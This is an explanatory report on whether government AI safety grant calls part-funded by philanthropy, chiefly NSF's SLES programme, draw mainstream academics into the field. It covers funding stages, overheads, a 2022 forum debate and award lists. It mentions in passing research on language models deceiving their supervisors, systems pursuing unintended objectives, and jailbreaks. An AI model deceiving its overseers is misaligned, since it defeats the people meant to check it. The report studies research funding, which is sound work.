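# Do Government Grant Calls Part-Funded by Philanthropy Draw Mainstream Academics into AI Safety Research?

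## What is an agency co-funded grant call, and what counts as drawing a researcher in?

An agency co-funded call is a public competition for research grants, run by a government agency and partly paid for by philanthropists or other outside funders. AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, has two main examples. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, ran the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) programme in 2023 and 2024 with money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and its close partner Good Ventures, a foundation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project with outside partners.

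Supporters of such calls hope that the agency's name will attract established academics who would never apply to a foundation, and that these academics will keep working on safety after the funding ends. Both this hope and the main doubt about it predate the two programmes. In early 2022 a group of AI safety advocates tried to persuade NSF to include the subject in a different programme, the Convergence Accelerator. Their appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Help expand funding for AI safety*, quoted an email in which the researcher Shiri Dori-Hacohen predicted a "ripple effect", with more researchers learning about AI safety and perhaps shifting their work to it. One commenter thought the grants would go largely to academics in neighbouring fields who could "reframe their research" as safety, which would dilute the field without advancing it.

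### From the gift to the award

The process starts with an agreement between funders, and NSF currently describes four stages. The two sides discuss shared priorities, then sign a memorandum of intent. NSF's template, *Memorandum of Intent* (2026), covers only broad areas of collaboration. They then write a partnership management plan, which specifies who pays for what and how closely the partner will follow the proposals and awards, before announcing the programme. NSF says that signing the memorandum generally takes less than a month. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *Philanthropy Partnerships Summit Report* describes a September 2025 meeting between NSF and 27 philanthropic organisations at which participants said that comparable memoranda took months. For the wider process, the LessWrong post that announced SLES, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, mentions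 "a year of negotiation".

The philanthropist then makes its gift to the agency. According to Open Philanthropy's two-sentence record of its SLES grant, it recommended $5,000,000 to NSF, which "will regrant the funds" to research projects. Under the U.S. Code's *General authority of Foundation*, NSF may use donated money only if the donor attaches no restriction beyond NSF's general purposes, with an exception for certain prize competitions. The grant record does not include the legal terms of the SLES gift, but the law and the four stages together suggest that a philanthropist has most of its influence early, while the partners are choosing the subject and drafting the call.

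From publication onwards the agency is in charge. The SLES call, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), set out the steps:

1. A university submits a proposal on behalf of a faculty member, with a project description of up to 15 pages. Employees of the two philanthropies may take no part in any proposal.
2. An NSF programme officer sends it to outside experts, usually between three and ten of them.
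3. The philanthropies "only observe" this review. They can see proposals, unattributed reviews and panel summaries, but NSF makes the decisions, and it tries to give applicants an answer within six months.
4. NSF makes the award to the university. The principal investigator, the researcher who leads the project, answers to NSF for it.

The academic never applies to the philanthropist or signs anything with it, but the philanthropist's role is visible. The SLES call showed both partners' logos beneath NSF's, NSF passes project reports to the partners, and winners must acknowledge the partners' support in publications. An academic with a strong objection to the donor would therefore have noticed that it was involved.

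Other designs require researchers to deal with the outside funder directly. UIDP's *Industry Government Joint Solicitations* (2022) reports that in NSF's 2021 programme with Amazon on fairness in AI, each jointly funded project had two separate awards, a grant from NSF and a contract or gift from Amazon. In the SLES design, all the money passes through the agency, so if the agency's name attracts researchers, the effect is most likely to appear there.

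In a direct philanthropic grant, a foundation chooses the recipients and awards the money under its own name, without a government agency. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical AI safety research with about $40 million to spend over five months, first asked for a 300-word expression of interest and promised a reply within two weeks. Applicants could expect a decision roughly two months after submitting a full proposal, and grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. The foundation's own staff made the selections, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its 21 research areas were "biased toward" subjects its evaluators knew.

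The recipient is often the same either way. Open Philanthropy recommended $562,128 over two years to Northeastern University for Professor David Bau's work on interpreting large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The two routes differ in whose name is on the call and who picks the winners. Direct grants are also open to newcomers, since the 2025 call invited applications from people who had "barely thought about" its topics.

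### Who is a mainstream academic, and what is safety?

Here, a mainstream academic is a university researcher who had an established record outside the AI safety community when the call opened. The date matters because anyone who wins a safety grant will have a safety project on their record within a few months.

The AI safety community has its own institutions. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, describes a "parallel universe" in which young researchers train, find funding and publish without passing through ordinary academic channels. Many of the community's donors have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving.) Most computer science professors have spent their careers outside this community. But someone outside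 it can still work on AI safety, depending on what the term means.

In the broad sense, AI safety means making any system that uses machine learning dependable. The SLES call mostly used this sense. It listed robustness, reliability under uncertainty and safe behaviour in unfamiliar settings, and named health care, criminal justice and finance as areas where these matter. In the narrow sense, AI safety means preventing severe harm from highly capable, general AI systems. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call used this sense, focusing on systems that might pursue goals nobody gave them. The two senses overlap. NSF's concerns included a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to the narrow sense. However, NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, while Open Philanthropy put adversarial machine learning at the top of its list.

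Three invented professors show how much the choice of sense can matter.

| Before the grant | With the grant | Moved into safety, broad sense? | Moved into safety, narrow sense? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proves that learned aircraft controllers stay within limits | Does the same for a newer kind of controller | No, already there | No |
| Raises the accuracy of programs that read medical scans | Detects scans unlike any in the training data | Yes | No |
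| Proves that learned aircraft controllers stay within limits | Tests whether language models deceive the people supervising them | No, already there | Yes |

By the end, all three professors work on safety in the broad sense, so an agency could truthfully report three safety projects. Under each sense, one professor moved, but not the same one. The broad sense gives a higher headcount but hides the third professor's change of subject, which is the one most supporters of the narrow cause would care about.

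Larger estimates also depend on this choice. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, the pseudonymous forum author technicalities counted academics in areas adjacent to AI safety and concluded that their contribution was at least of the same order as that of effective altruism. The author had low confidence in the particular figures. Excluding adjacent areas would make the estimated academic contribution much smaller.

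### Reach, redirection and persistence

"Drawing a researcher in" bundles together three claims, and any of them can be false while the other two are true.

A call has reach if it brings in people who would not have applied to a philanthropic funder. A large number of applications doesn't show reach, because all of the applicants might also have applied to Open Philanthropy. Comparing the agency's list of applicants with the foundation's would help, but a professor who has just won an NSF grant has less reason to ask a foundation for money, so absence from the foundation's list doesn't prove that someone would not have applied there without the call. Evaluators could also ask applicants what they would have done, though answers to hypothetical questions are often unreliable.

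Redirection means that the grant changes what the researcher would otherwise have worked on. It excludes relabelling, where a researcher uses the call's wording to describe work they would have done anyway. A commenter in a 2022 discussion, *The role of academia in AI safety*, expected that universities that accepted money for a professorship in the subject would spend it on whatever their professors "would have been doing anyway" and add the right words to the press releases. Award abstracts are weak evidence of redirection because applicants write them to fit the call.

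Even when a researcher really does change subject, the grant may not be the cause. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety was now a "super, super hot topic" in traditional computer science departments. Applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. A forum post, *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, anticipated this shift, with more traditional funders and more academics open to the work. Some professors would therefore have moved into safety without a grant. Comparing winners before and after the award would wrongly attribute their moves to the grant, so it is better to compare winners with similar researchers who did not get the money.

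Persistence is whether the researcher still works on the new topic after the grant ends. NSF requires a final report within 120 days of a grant's expiry and no reports after that. Publications from later years are the natural evidence, but for a recent programme they do not exist yet.

People who evaluate innovation policy call this family of questions "behavioural additionality". Gök and Edler, in *The use of behavioural additionality evaluation in innovation policy making*, examine how evaluators judge whether a policy changes the behaviour of the people and firms it supports. In slides hosted by fteval, Gök traces the first explicit use of the term to Buisseret and colleagues in 1995, who used it to mean a persistent change in behaviour. That definition combines redirection and persistence. For research grants it is better to separate them, because a professor can sincerely change subject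 for three years and then go back.

### A rough estimate

The three tests combine into a simple estimate of how many lasting entrants a call produces:

lasting entrants = N × a × r × p

N is the number of funded investigators. Reach (a) is the fraction of them who would not have sought philanthropic money. Redirection (r) is the fraction of that group who changed topic because of the grant. Persistence (p) is the fraction of those who changed topic who stayed on the new topic after the grant ended.

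Nobody has measured these shares for an AI safety call, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a programme spends $20 million on 40 investigators. With shares of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3:

40 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 2.88

That is about 3 lasting entrants, at about $7 million each. With shares of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6:

40 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 13.44

With these shares, there are about 13 entrants, at about $1.5 million each. A reasonable person could believe either set of shares before seeing any evidence, yet the cost per entrant differs by a factor of more than four because moderate differences between the shares multiply together.

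The two programmes would look identical from the outside, since both would have 40 investigators and $20 million. Award figures in general can't distinguish such cases. NSF's announcement of $10.9 million in SLES awards, for example, showed that the money had gone to research under the programme's name, but it was compatible with any value of a, r or p, including zero.

The cost per entrant also depends on whose money one counts. If a philanthropist had supplied a quarter of the hypothetical $20 million, it would have spent about $1.7 million per entrant in the first case and $0.4 million in the second. These figures are right only if the agency would otherwise have spent its share on something with no value to the philanthropist.

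The formula N × a × r × p does not count an investigator who would have asked a foundation for money, even if the foundation would have refused. It also omits several effects that might matter more than the professors themselves. For example, grants pay for doctoral students and postdocs, who have less of an earlier subject to return to, and the formula does not count a student who stays in the field for a career.

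Rejected applicants don't appear either. Writing a proposal takes reading and often new collaborators, and some applicants may pursue the work without the grant. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2019), in *The important thing is not to win, it is to take part*, studied a Swiss funding programme and found that scientists who entered the competition extended their knowledge base and their network of collaborators whether or not they won. This gives reason to doubt that a call affects only its winners, although a wider knowledge base isn't yet a new research topic. If losing applicants change too, testing for redirection by comparing winners with losers will understate the call's effect.

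A call may affect people who never apply. In the LessWrong discussion of the 2022 appeal *Help expand funding for AI safety*, one commenter guessed that the extra money would matter less than the field's change in status, since NSF grants work as "a credential of sorts" for a line of inquiry. If that is right, some researchers would enter the field because of a call that never funded them.

Finally, the formula leaves out the value of the research. A professor who relabels an old project on detecting unfamiliar inputs, finishes it and returns to computer vision adds nothing to the count of lasting entrants, though the method might still be worth the grant money.

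## Why might an academic apply to a government agency but not to a foundation?

There are five plausible reasons. A government grant may count for more towards tenure and promotion, and it pays more of the university's overheads. Academics know how government agencies' peer review works, and university research offices pass on the agencies' notices. Some academics also distrust funders linked to effective altruism.

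There seems to be no published survey or interview study of why academics applied to one kind of AI safety funder and not the other. The evidence for each reason is therefore indirect, and some reasons are supported by little more than argument.

The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from people who asked researchers about AI safety in general. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn summarised 100 to 200 conversations he had as a student in Tübingen, mostly with PhD students and only a handful with professors. Many asked how they could contribute, but were often more interested in making their existing topic sound like safety than in changing it much. They also knew that safety work could hurt their careers, because they might not be able to publish it and other academics might not take it seriously.

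Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed nearly 100 AI researchers. The invitations did not mention AI safety, which should have helped avoid a sample of enthusiasts. However, Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of those invited replied, and thought this favoured sociable people who had time or wanted the payment. According to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* (2022), a forum post that collects such results, only 39% of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values.

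The same post covers an early-2021 survey by AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field. Academics who responded worried less about funding than people in industry did, and were more interested in reading lists, overviews and project ideas. Only about 30 academics answered, and someone who had worked on the survey estimated that half of all respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. If professors are similar, the money in a call may attract them less than a problem they know how to work on, and either an agency or a foundation can present such a problem.

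### Career credit and peer review

A government grant may bring more career credit. Hobbhahn's contacts described the risk that colleagues might dismiss a researcher's topic as unserious. A researcher with an NSF grant can respond that outside experts reviewed the proposal and a federal agency chose to fund it. NSF presented its support as a signal when it announced the first SLES awards, saying that its commitment to the subject "sends a clear message to the AI research community".

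But nobody appears to have measured whether promotion committees give more credit for a federal safety grant than for a foundation's. Hobbhahn's contacts worried about publications and citations, and a professor can publish equally well with either kind of money. The argument also fits junior faculty best, since many established academics already have tenure. Of the people Hobbhahn met, postdocs and professors were the most dismissive. If this was partly because their status depended on their current field, as he suspected, an NSF grant would do little to remove that reason.

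Another attraction of a government agency is that academics know how it reviews proposals. Many professors have both submitted proposals to NSF and judged other people's, so they know what a good one looks like. At Open Philanthropy, staff chose the winners, and a professor with no contacts in the field would have had to guess what they wanted, though the 300-word first stage of its 2025 call meant that guessing took little effort. Hobbhahn noticed that PhD students and postdocs tended to ignore blog posts about safety but took papers seriously, even those without peer review. So academics do care whether an idea comes in an academic form, but it is much less clear whether they would pass up a grant because foundation staff were choosing the winners.

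### Overheads

Overheads, or indirect costs, are what a university spends on buildings, administration and other things it can't assign to one project. They are the best documented of the five reasons. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities' overheads to 10% of a project's direct costs, and the funder's guidance for institutions calls this limit "non-negotiable". US agencies normally pay a rate that each university negotiates with the federal government, which is often several times higher.

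Suppose a project has $500,000 in direct costs and the university's federal overhead rate is 50%, applied to the whole budget for simplicity. A federal grant would bring the university $250,000 for overheads. Coefficient Giving would pay at most $50,000.

Even federal money usually does not cover the full costs. Attain Partners (2026), consultants writing for two university associations, note that the government caps reimbursement of administrative costs at 26%. The Association of American Universities also says that federal funding falls short of full costs. These organisations lobby for higher payments, but the cap is public record.

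The agency's higher overheads give university administrators a clear reason to prefer it, but the professor may be better off with a foundation. If the funder fixes the total award at $750,000 and overheads come out of it, a 50% rate leaves $500,000 for research, while a 10% rate leaves about $682,000. The administrators' preference for federal money therefore affects who applies only if they discourage professors from seeking foundation grants or reward them for bringing in overheads.

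Some universities don't discourage applications to foundations that limit overhead. The University of Utah accepts a foundation's published limit as a matter of policy, provided the foundation applies it to every institution. *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures*, published by NEA, lists reasons why a university might take an underfunded grant, including prestige, support for junior faculty and the hope of later funding. But the AAU (2017) explains that foundation money also lowers the overhead rate on a university's federal grants, because the government includes that money in the denominator when it calculates the rate.

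The federal advantage may also shrink. JAG (2025), a group of research associations, reported that NSF and three other agencies had proposed a 15% cap, which litigation had so far blocked. Under that cap, the university in the example would get $75,000 from the agency, only $25,000 more than from Coefficient Giving.

A philanthropist's money buys less research when it goes through an agency that pays higher overheads. If SLES awards carried ordinary federal overheads, then at a 50% rate the $5 million from Open Philanthropy would have bought about $3.3 million of direct research. Given directly to universities at a 10% overhead rate, it would have bought about $4.5 million.

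### Notices and donors

A professor who has never heard of AI alignment will not look for a foundation that funds it. An NSF call can reach that professor anyway, because research offices routinely circulate federal opportunities. They also circulate foundations' calls, and nobody seems to have published figures on which AI safety notices they forward. The AI Safety Support survey is weak evidence that awareness matters. The commenter who had worked on it recalled that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents, a very wide range, wanted help that already existed but that they didn't know about. Most of these people had gone out of their way to answer a survey on AI safety, so a typical professor of computer vision would probably know less.

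Academics might avoid foundations because they are uneasy about the donors, and this reason has the most vivid evidence. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. But both were describing attitudes to a community and its ideas, and academics who find a community odd might still accept its money.

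There are also public complaints about the money itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers worried that a survey by the research group AI Impacts leaned towards alarm, and links their concern partly to the group's funding from Open Philanthropy and similar organisations. But they were questioning someone else's results, so this doesn't show a professor declining to apply for a grant.

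Some evidence counts against this idea. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers, has been popular with safety funders. In a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about why academics in language processing had taken it up: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." At least in that field, some mainstream academics seem to have been drawn in by funding that didn't come through a government agency.

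A co-funded call would also help with only one kind of unease about donors. The SLES call carried the philanthropies' logos, so someone who objected to them on principle would have objected to the call too. The agency's name is more useful to a professor who doesn't mind the donors but doesn't want to explain them to a head of department.

### Why the foundation might be the better choice

NSF posted the SLES call on 27 February 2023 with two deadlines, 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024. A professor who had an idea in June 2023 would have had to wait seven months for the second deadline, and would have received an answer in about July 2024 if NSF met its six-month target. Under Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, the same professor could have expected a decision within a few months.

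Delay is a serious drawback in a fast-moving field. Hobbhahn, who went on to run the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. He was complaining about the pace of conferences, and NSF is slower than they are.

Reviewers also have to judge a proposal against the agency's call, which may be a year old, and a good idea outside its scope is ineligible. SLES, for example, excluded work on securing systems against adversaries, however relevant it was to safety. Foundations also publish lists of topics, but their staff can make exceptions more easily.

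Paperwork and slow decisions deter some people more than others. A professor who has relied on federal grants for 15 years has help with the forms and is used to planning around the wait. Someone who already works on AI safety, expects very capable systems soon and can get philanthropic money in weeks has much less reason to apply. Slow decisions might therefore raise the share of mainstream academics among applicants, which would increase the call's reach but would not be evidence for or against redirection.

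### The debate of early 2022

In January 2022, NSF was asking the public to suggest topics for the 2023 round of its Convergence Accelerator. Evan R. Murphy's *Help expand funding for AI safety* (2022), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 20 January, asked volunteers to send coordinated replies by 28 February. It quoted an email from Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who wrote that a similar campaign had led NSF to choose disinformation as a topic for 2021. She said this brought $9 million in federal funding, some of it for her own research, and many later opportunities. She thought that even a failed campaign might help by making NSF's programme managers take AI safety more seriously.

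A user called Larks replied the next day that philanthropists had plenty of money for AI safety and used well-connected experts to hand it out quickly, but struggled to find enough good applicants. Larks argued that NSF's process was long and uncertain, and that its reviewers might have impressive qualifications without understanding the problem. Larks therefore expected good safety researchers to stay with the philanthropists, and NSF's money to go largely to "existing academics in related fields" who could reframe their research as safety. Larks agreed that NSF could significantly raise the field's prestige, but first wanted more confidence that its grantmakers would understand the idea.

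Murphy agreed there was some risk of dilution, but he thought a reasonable chance of more good research was worth some wasted money. He noted that a 2019 federal strategy for AI research already covered misspecified goals and long-term safety. As a compromise, he suggested that the campaigners could ask NSF to fund only mechanistic interpretability, which he thought most alignment researchers considered useful and which was less likely to drift. He also warned that money might not stay plentiful, because new training programmes or greater awareness of AI risk could quickly bring in more researchers.

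Larks asked for numbers. NSF spent about $8.5 billion a year, and this programme had only $12.5 million. Larks was confident that even if NSF somehow devoted 2% of its budget, or $170 million, to AI safety, the existing philanthropic funders could have paid for good proposals worth that much themselves.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, went further and called NSF involvement "likely net-negative for the world". In what he described as a very rough outline, he said he had talked to several people in effective altruism and AI alignment who had taken government funding. He thought all of them had regretted it and had found that it strongly distorted their research. He believed that agencies had derailed whole fields this way, and gave nanotechnology as an example. He also expected NSF's involvement to attract hostile actors, and worried that prestigious research on the dangers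 of advanced AI might encourage a race to build it.

Habryka did not name the people he had spoken to or explain what had happened in nanotechnology, so neither claim is easy to check. Those people were also already committed to the field, so their regret is much stronger evidence about how federal money affects researchers with a safety agenda than about how it affects mainstream academics who have never had one.

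Larks and Murphy both expected academics from outside the community to take NSF's money, and both expected some of the work to be of little use. Their main disagreement was over whether such work does harm beyond wasting money. If it doesn't, a few good projects can justify a programme, especially when taxpayers fund most of it. But a programme with some excellent winners could still do harm if the useless work changes what "AI safety" means to reviewers, students and later funders.

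### What each side should expect to see

None of the participants put their views as formal predictions, but the views imply some.

| View | What should follow if it is right | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larks: good safety researchers will prefer philanthropic money | Few winners already have a safety record or philanthropic safety grants | Many winners do |
| Larks: academics will reframe existing work | Winners' papers after the award closely resemble their earlier ones | Winners take up new safety topics more often than similar academics without the grant |
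| Habryka: agency money distorts research | Researchers with a safety agenda drift from it once they have agency money | Their work stays on course, or drifts no more than that of philanthropic grantees |
| Dori-Hacohen: a call has a ripple effect | Researchers the call did not fund enter the field, and further funding follows | Activity stops when the programme's money does |
| Murphy: some good research justifies the waste | Specialists in narrow AI safety use at least some of the results | They ignore nearly all of them |

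The first row is the easiest to check, because award lists and foundation grants are public. If Larks was wrong and most winners already had philanthropic grants, the call's reach was poor. This is awkward for the call's supporters, because good reach requires Larks to be right about who applies but wrong about what they do next.

The table leaves out prestige because it is very hard to test. AI safety became more respectable in universities for many reasons after 2022, so the effect of one NSF programme is probably impossible to isolate.

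### Premises that have dated

The claim that money exceeded good applicants has held up worst. Habryka saw no substantial chance that the abundance would end within a few years, but the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to effective altruist causes, and Longterm Wiki, a reference site, describes the collapse as a significant disruption to AI safety funding.

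The supply of people also grew, as Murphy had suggested it might. Applications to the training programme MATS have surged, and it is now nearly as selective as Harvard, according to Transformer. But MATS trains early-career researchers, so this doesn't show that experienced researchers are no longer scarce. Larks's confidence that philanthropists could spend on a large scale looks better supported, since Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI.

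Larks was also criticising a plan in which outsiders would write to NSF through a public comment form. In SLES, a philanthropist that cared about the narrow sense of safety was a partner before the call appeared. NSF's reviewers may still not have shared its understanding, but the partnership was a better opportunity to convey it than a comment form.

Murphy's compromise, an NSF programme limited to mechanistic interpretability, has also become dated. In 2023 it would have tied academics to a research direction that some safety researchers later came to doubt. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in the subject "misguided", and Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its own work on it.

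## Whom did the US National Science Foundation's programme fund?

SLES mostly funded engineers and computer scientists who work on autonomous machines. NSF announced 11 projects in 2023. Eight were about robots, vehicles, power systems, control or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Two were about generative AI, and one was about recognising unfamiliar data. At least three more followed in 2024, including one on large language models.

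Few of these projects were about preventing severe harm from highly capable, general AI. Universities' accounts of the winners suggest that many were working in or near their existing fields, but there is too little information to say how many would have done the same research without the grants.

### Money, eligibility and timing

NSF planned to spend $20 million, half in fiscal year 2023 and half in 2024. It offered two sizes of grant. Foundation projects could receive up to $800,000 over as long as three years, and Synergy projects could receive between $800,001 and $1.5 million over as long as four. NSF expected to make up to five Foundation awards and four Synergy awards at each deadline. At the maximum sizes, these would use up the whole annual budget:

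5 × $0.8 million + 4 × $1.5 million = $10 million

Open Philanthropy recorded a $5 million grant, a quarter of the planned total. If the partners gave nothing else, NSF paid the rest.

The philanthropic money may have gone only to particular awards, but the two abstracts described here are too few to tell. The abstract of a project at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln and Augusta University, reproduced on the grant-search site FindGrants, has a line crediting a partnership between NSF and Open Philanthropy. The abstract of a 2024 project at Georgia Tech, which appears in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, has no such line.

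Only organisations in the United States could apply. Most were universities and colleges, including community colleges, though non-profit research laboratories were also eligible. A university could submit any number of proposals, but each investigator could join only one proposal per deadline and hold a leading role in at most two awards over the life of the programme. These limits made it harder for a few established safety researchers to take most of the money. NSF set no special limit on overheads, so the awards presumably covered them at each university's ordinary federal rate.

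Applicants had 88 days from the call's publication to the first deadline. Hunter (2023), in *Webinar on NSF Proposal Solicitation*, advertised an NSF question session on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, which tries to interest computing researchers in ambitious new problems. This is a small example of how an agency call can reach people who don't follow AI safety. But the session took place on 5 April, when only 51 days remained before the deadline.

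A professor with a rough idea could write 15 pages in that time. Someone who had never thought about safety would also have had to learn the subject, find collaborators and plan how to validate the work, and could not have sent a short preliminary proposal first. The second deadline came almost 11 months after publication, so it probably makes more sense to look for newcomers among the 2024 winners.

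NSF said that the programme "aims to create a community of researchers" who would combine the design of safe systems with rigorous reasoning about their safety. It told applicants to budget for an annual meeting of investigators and encouraged their students and postdocs to attend. NSF would consider the programme a success if the developers of future systems could explain informally why a system was safe to deploy and then back up the explanation with rigorous evidence. This standard did not depend on how many people joined the community or stayed in it, so SLES could succeed even if every winner went back to an old topic, as long as developers used the methods.

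### How the requirements favoured control and robotics

Every proposal needed four labelled sections, and NSF returned any proposal that lacked one of them without review:

1. **Components:** the parts of the system that learn, and why they are appropriate for it.
2. **Rationale:** a plain-language account of what safety means for the system as a whole, based on a precise mathematical definition or on empirical evidence.
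3. **Safety plan:** the conditions under which the system should be safe, and at least partly automated or interactive techniques for establishing how safe it is.
4. **Validation:** a plan to check these techniques through simulation, prototypes and work with actual systems. Synergy projects had to include experiments on an actual system.

The Nebraska and Augusta project shows how well these headings suit some kinds of research. Its learning components are neural networks in autonomous vehicles. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes safety as protection from accidents such as collisions with other vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians. According to the abstract on FindGrants, the researchers will develop probabilistic star temporal logic, a formal language for stating precise requirements about what a system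 does over time when its behaviour is uncertain. They will also build tools that check whether neural networks meet those requirements, then try the tools on small autonomous cars. NSF's call explicitly allowed this kind of reduced-scale validation.

Suppose a professor wanted to find out whether a language model deceives the people supervising it. The model is the component, and is fairly easy to experiment on. The professor would also have to define deception exactly and state the conditions under which the model should be honest, even though its users can type almost anything. NSF accepted empirical definitions of safety, so the professor could have proposed to measure and reduce the rate of deceptive answers on a set of tests. Such a proposal was eligible, but would have been harder to write than one in control theory, which studies how to keep a machine's behaviour within set limits,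 or in formal verification, where researchers try to prove that a system meets its specification. Researchers in those fields already stated their assumptions and guarantees in roughly the form NSF wanted.

Other parts of the call better suited AI safety research in the narrow sense. NSF suggested that researchers might need to reverse-engineer a model's "internal logic" to find unexpected behaviour that external tests would miss. This is close to mechanistic interpretability. NSF also accepted that it might be impossible to verify safety for every input.

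The bias towards control and robotics reflects the programme's origins. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of an NSF workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, states that the need for safety in autonomous systems for control and robotics "was the catalyst" for SLES. It adds that safety is less well defined for other uses of AI, such as chatbots, but no less important. The workshop was also a meeting of the programme's investigators. According to ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, its organisers wanted to use themes from safety research in the machine learning community "to broaden the scope of SLES". By February 2025, the organisers seem to have thought that the programme covered only part of the field.

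NSF's exclusion of research on securing systems against adversaries also affected who could apply. It presumably ruled out most work on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Academics who study such attacks are already close to AI safety in the narrow sense, and some of them might have been the easiest to draw in. The University of Virginia's winning project, which has "adversarial" in its title, exposes driving software to rare, realistic situations that may make it fail, but involves no attacker.

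NSF also rejected proposals that would increase safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. The wording does not exclude all research that makes AI much more capable, as one reader pointed out at the time, although some AI safety advocates welcomed it as a ban on such research. A tool for understanding how models work could qualify even if developers later used it mostly to build stronger models.

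### How many people applied, and how NSF chose

NSF does not seem to have published the number of SLES proposals or the success rate, though it holds both figures. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures may also be able to work them out, because as partners they had access to the proposals during the review.

Michael Littman, the director of one of the NSF divisions behind the programme, told Federal News Network that NSF had received what appeared to be "some really fantastic proposals", but he did not say how many. NSF funded a quarter of the first-round proposals if there were 44, or one in twenty if there were 220. A total of 220 would suggest much wider interest among academics, but not that any of them were new to safety. More unsuccessful applicants would also give evaluators more people to compare with the winners, though evaluators would need NSF's cooperation because it keeps its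 reviews confidential.

In the first round, NSF had expected to make nine awards worth $10 million but announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million, an average of just under $1 million each. This is indirect evidence that it had no trouble finding enough proposals it wanted to fund.

Reviewers assessed the four required sections and applied NSF's two standard criteria: whether a project could advance knowledge and whether it could benefit society. As part of those criteria, they had to consider how well qualified the individual or team was to do the work.

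This is a sensible way to choose projects likely to succeed, but it may discourage people from changing topic. A control theorist who proposes a control project can point to years of relevant papers. If the same person proposes to study deception in language models, reviewers may reasonably wonder whether someone else would do it better. NSF asked reviewers to look for original ideas, which could help a newcomer with an unusual approach. But it did not reserve money for people new to safety or ask applicants how the project differed from their earlier work.

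Open Philanthropy classified its grant under potential risks from advanced AI, which suggests it cared about the narrow sense. But it was an observer of the review, so it had no formal way to favour a narrow project over a better-rated robotics proposal.

### The awards

The 2023 projects below are those in NSF's announcement, which lists the universities but not the investigators. Some of the investigators' names come from university news articles. Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, names Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of Penn's robotics laboratory, and Mallon's companion article names their colleague Dinesh Jayaraman. Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, names the three investigators on the project led by Naira Hovakimyan.

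For 2024, there seems to be no similar announcement, although NSF's archived programme page links to a list of awards. Universities have described at least three projects:

- At Georgia Tech, Kyriakos Vamvoudakis received $400,000, which Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* calls the university's first SLES grant. His award is part of a collaborative project.
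- At the University of New Hampshire, Begum (2025), in *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*, presented a Synergy project on robots that help older people at home. UNH's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* gives the amount as $1,499,417, which is $583 below the maximum.
- At the University of Illinois, Han Zhao and Tong Zhang received $800,000 for work on language models, as reported by Adams (2024), in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*.

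In the last column, a project counts as narrow if its public description covers both general-purpose AI and severe or long-term dangers from it. A project is doubtful if the description covers only one of these, or if a specialist has singled out the investigator's work as relevant to general AI. All other projects are broad. The fields are also judgements, based on the project descriptions and the investigators' departments.

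| Year | University and known investigators | Main field | Project | Sense of safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Wisconsin-Madison (Sharon Li) | Machine learning | Detect data outside the normal range | Doubtful |
| 2023 | Princeton | Robotics and computer vision | Monitor robots and intervene when necessary | Broad |
| 2023 | Virginia Tech; UC Berkeley | Power systems | Keep learned systems safe during rare events | Broad |
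| 2023 | Michigan; Arizona State; Ohio State | Reinforcement learning | Add safety guarantees to reinforcement learning | Broad |
| 2023 | Pennsylvania (Dinesh Jayaraman and others) | Reinforcement learning, formal methods and robotics | Train systems under precise safety constraints | Broad |
| 2023 | Harvard | Theory of generative AI | Assure that AI keeps to its intended behaviour | Narrow |
| 2023 | Illinois; South Carolina (Naira Hovakimyan, Shenlong Wang, Xiaofeng Wang) | Control | Let autonomous systems adapt safely to unexpected changes | Broad |
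| 2023 | Pennsylvania; UC Berkeley (Nikolai Matni, George Pappas) | Control and robotics | Balance safety against the need to collect new data | Broad |
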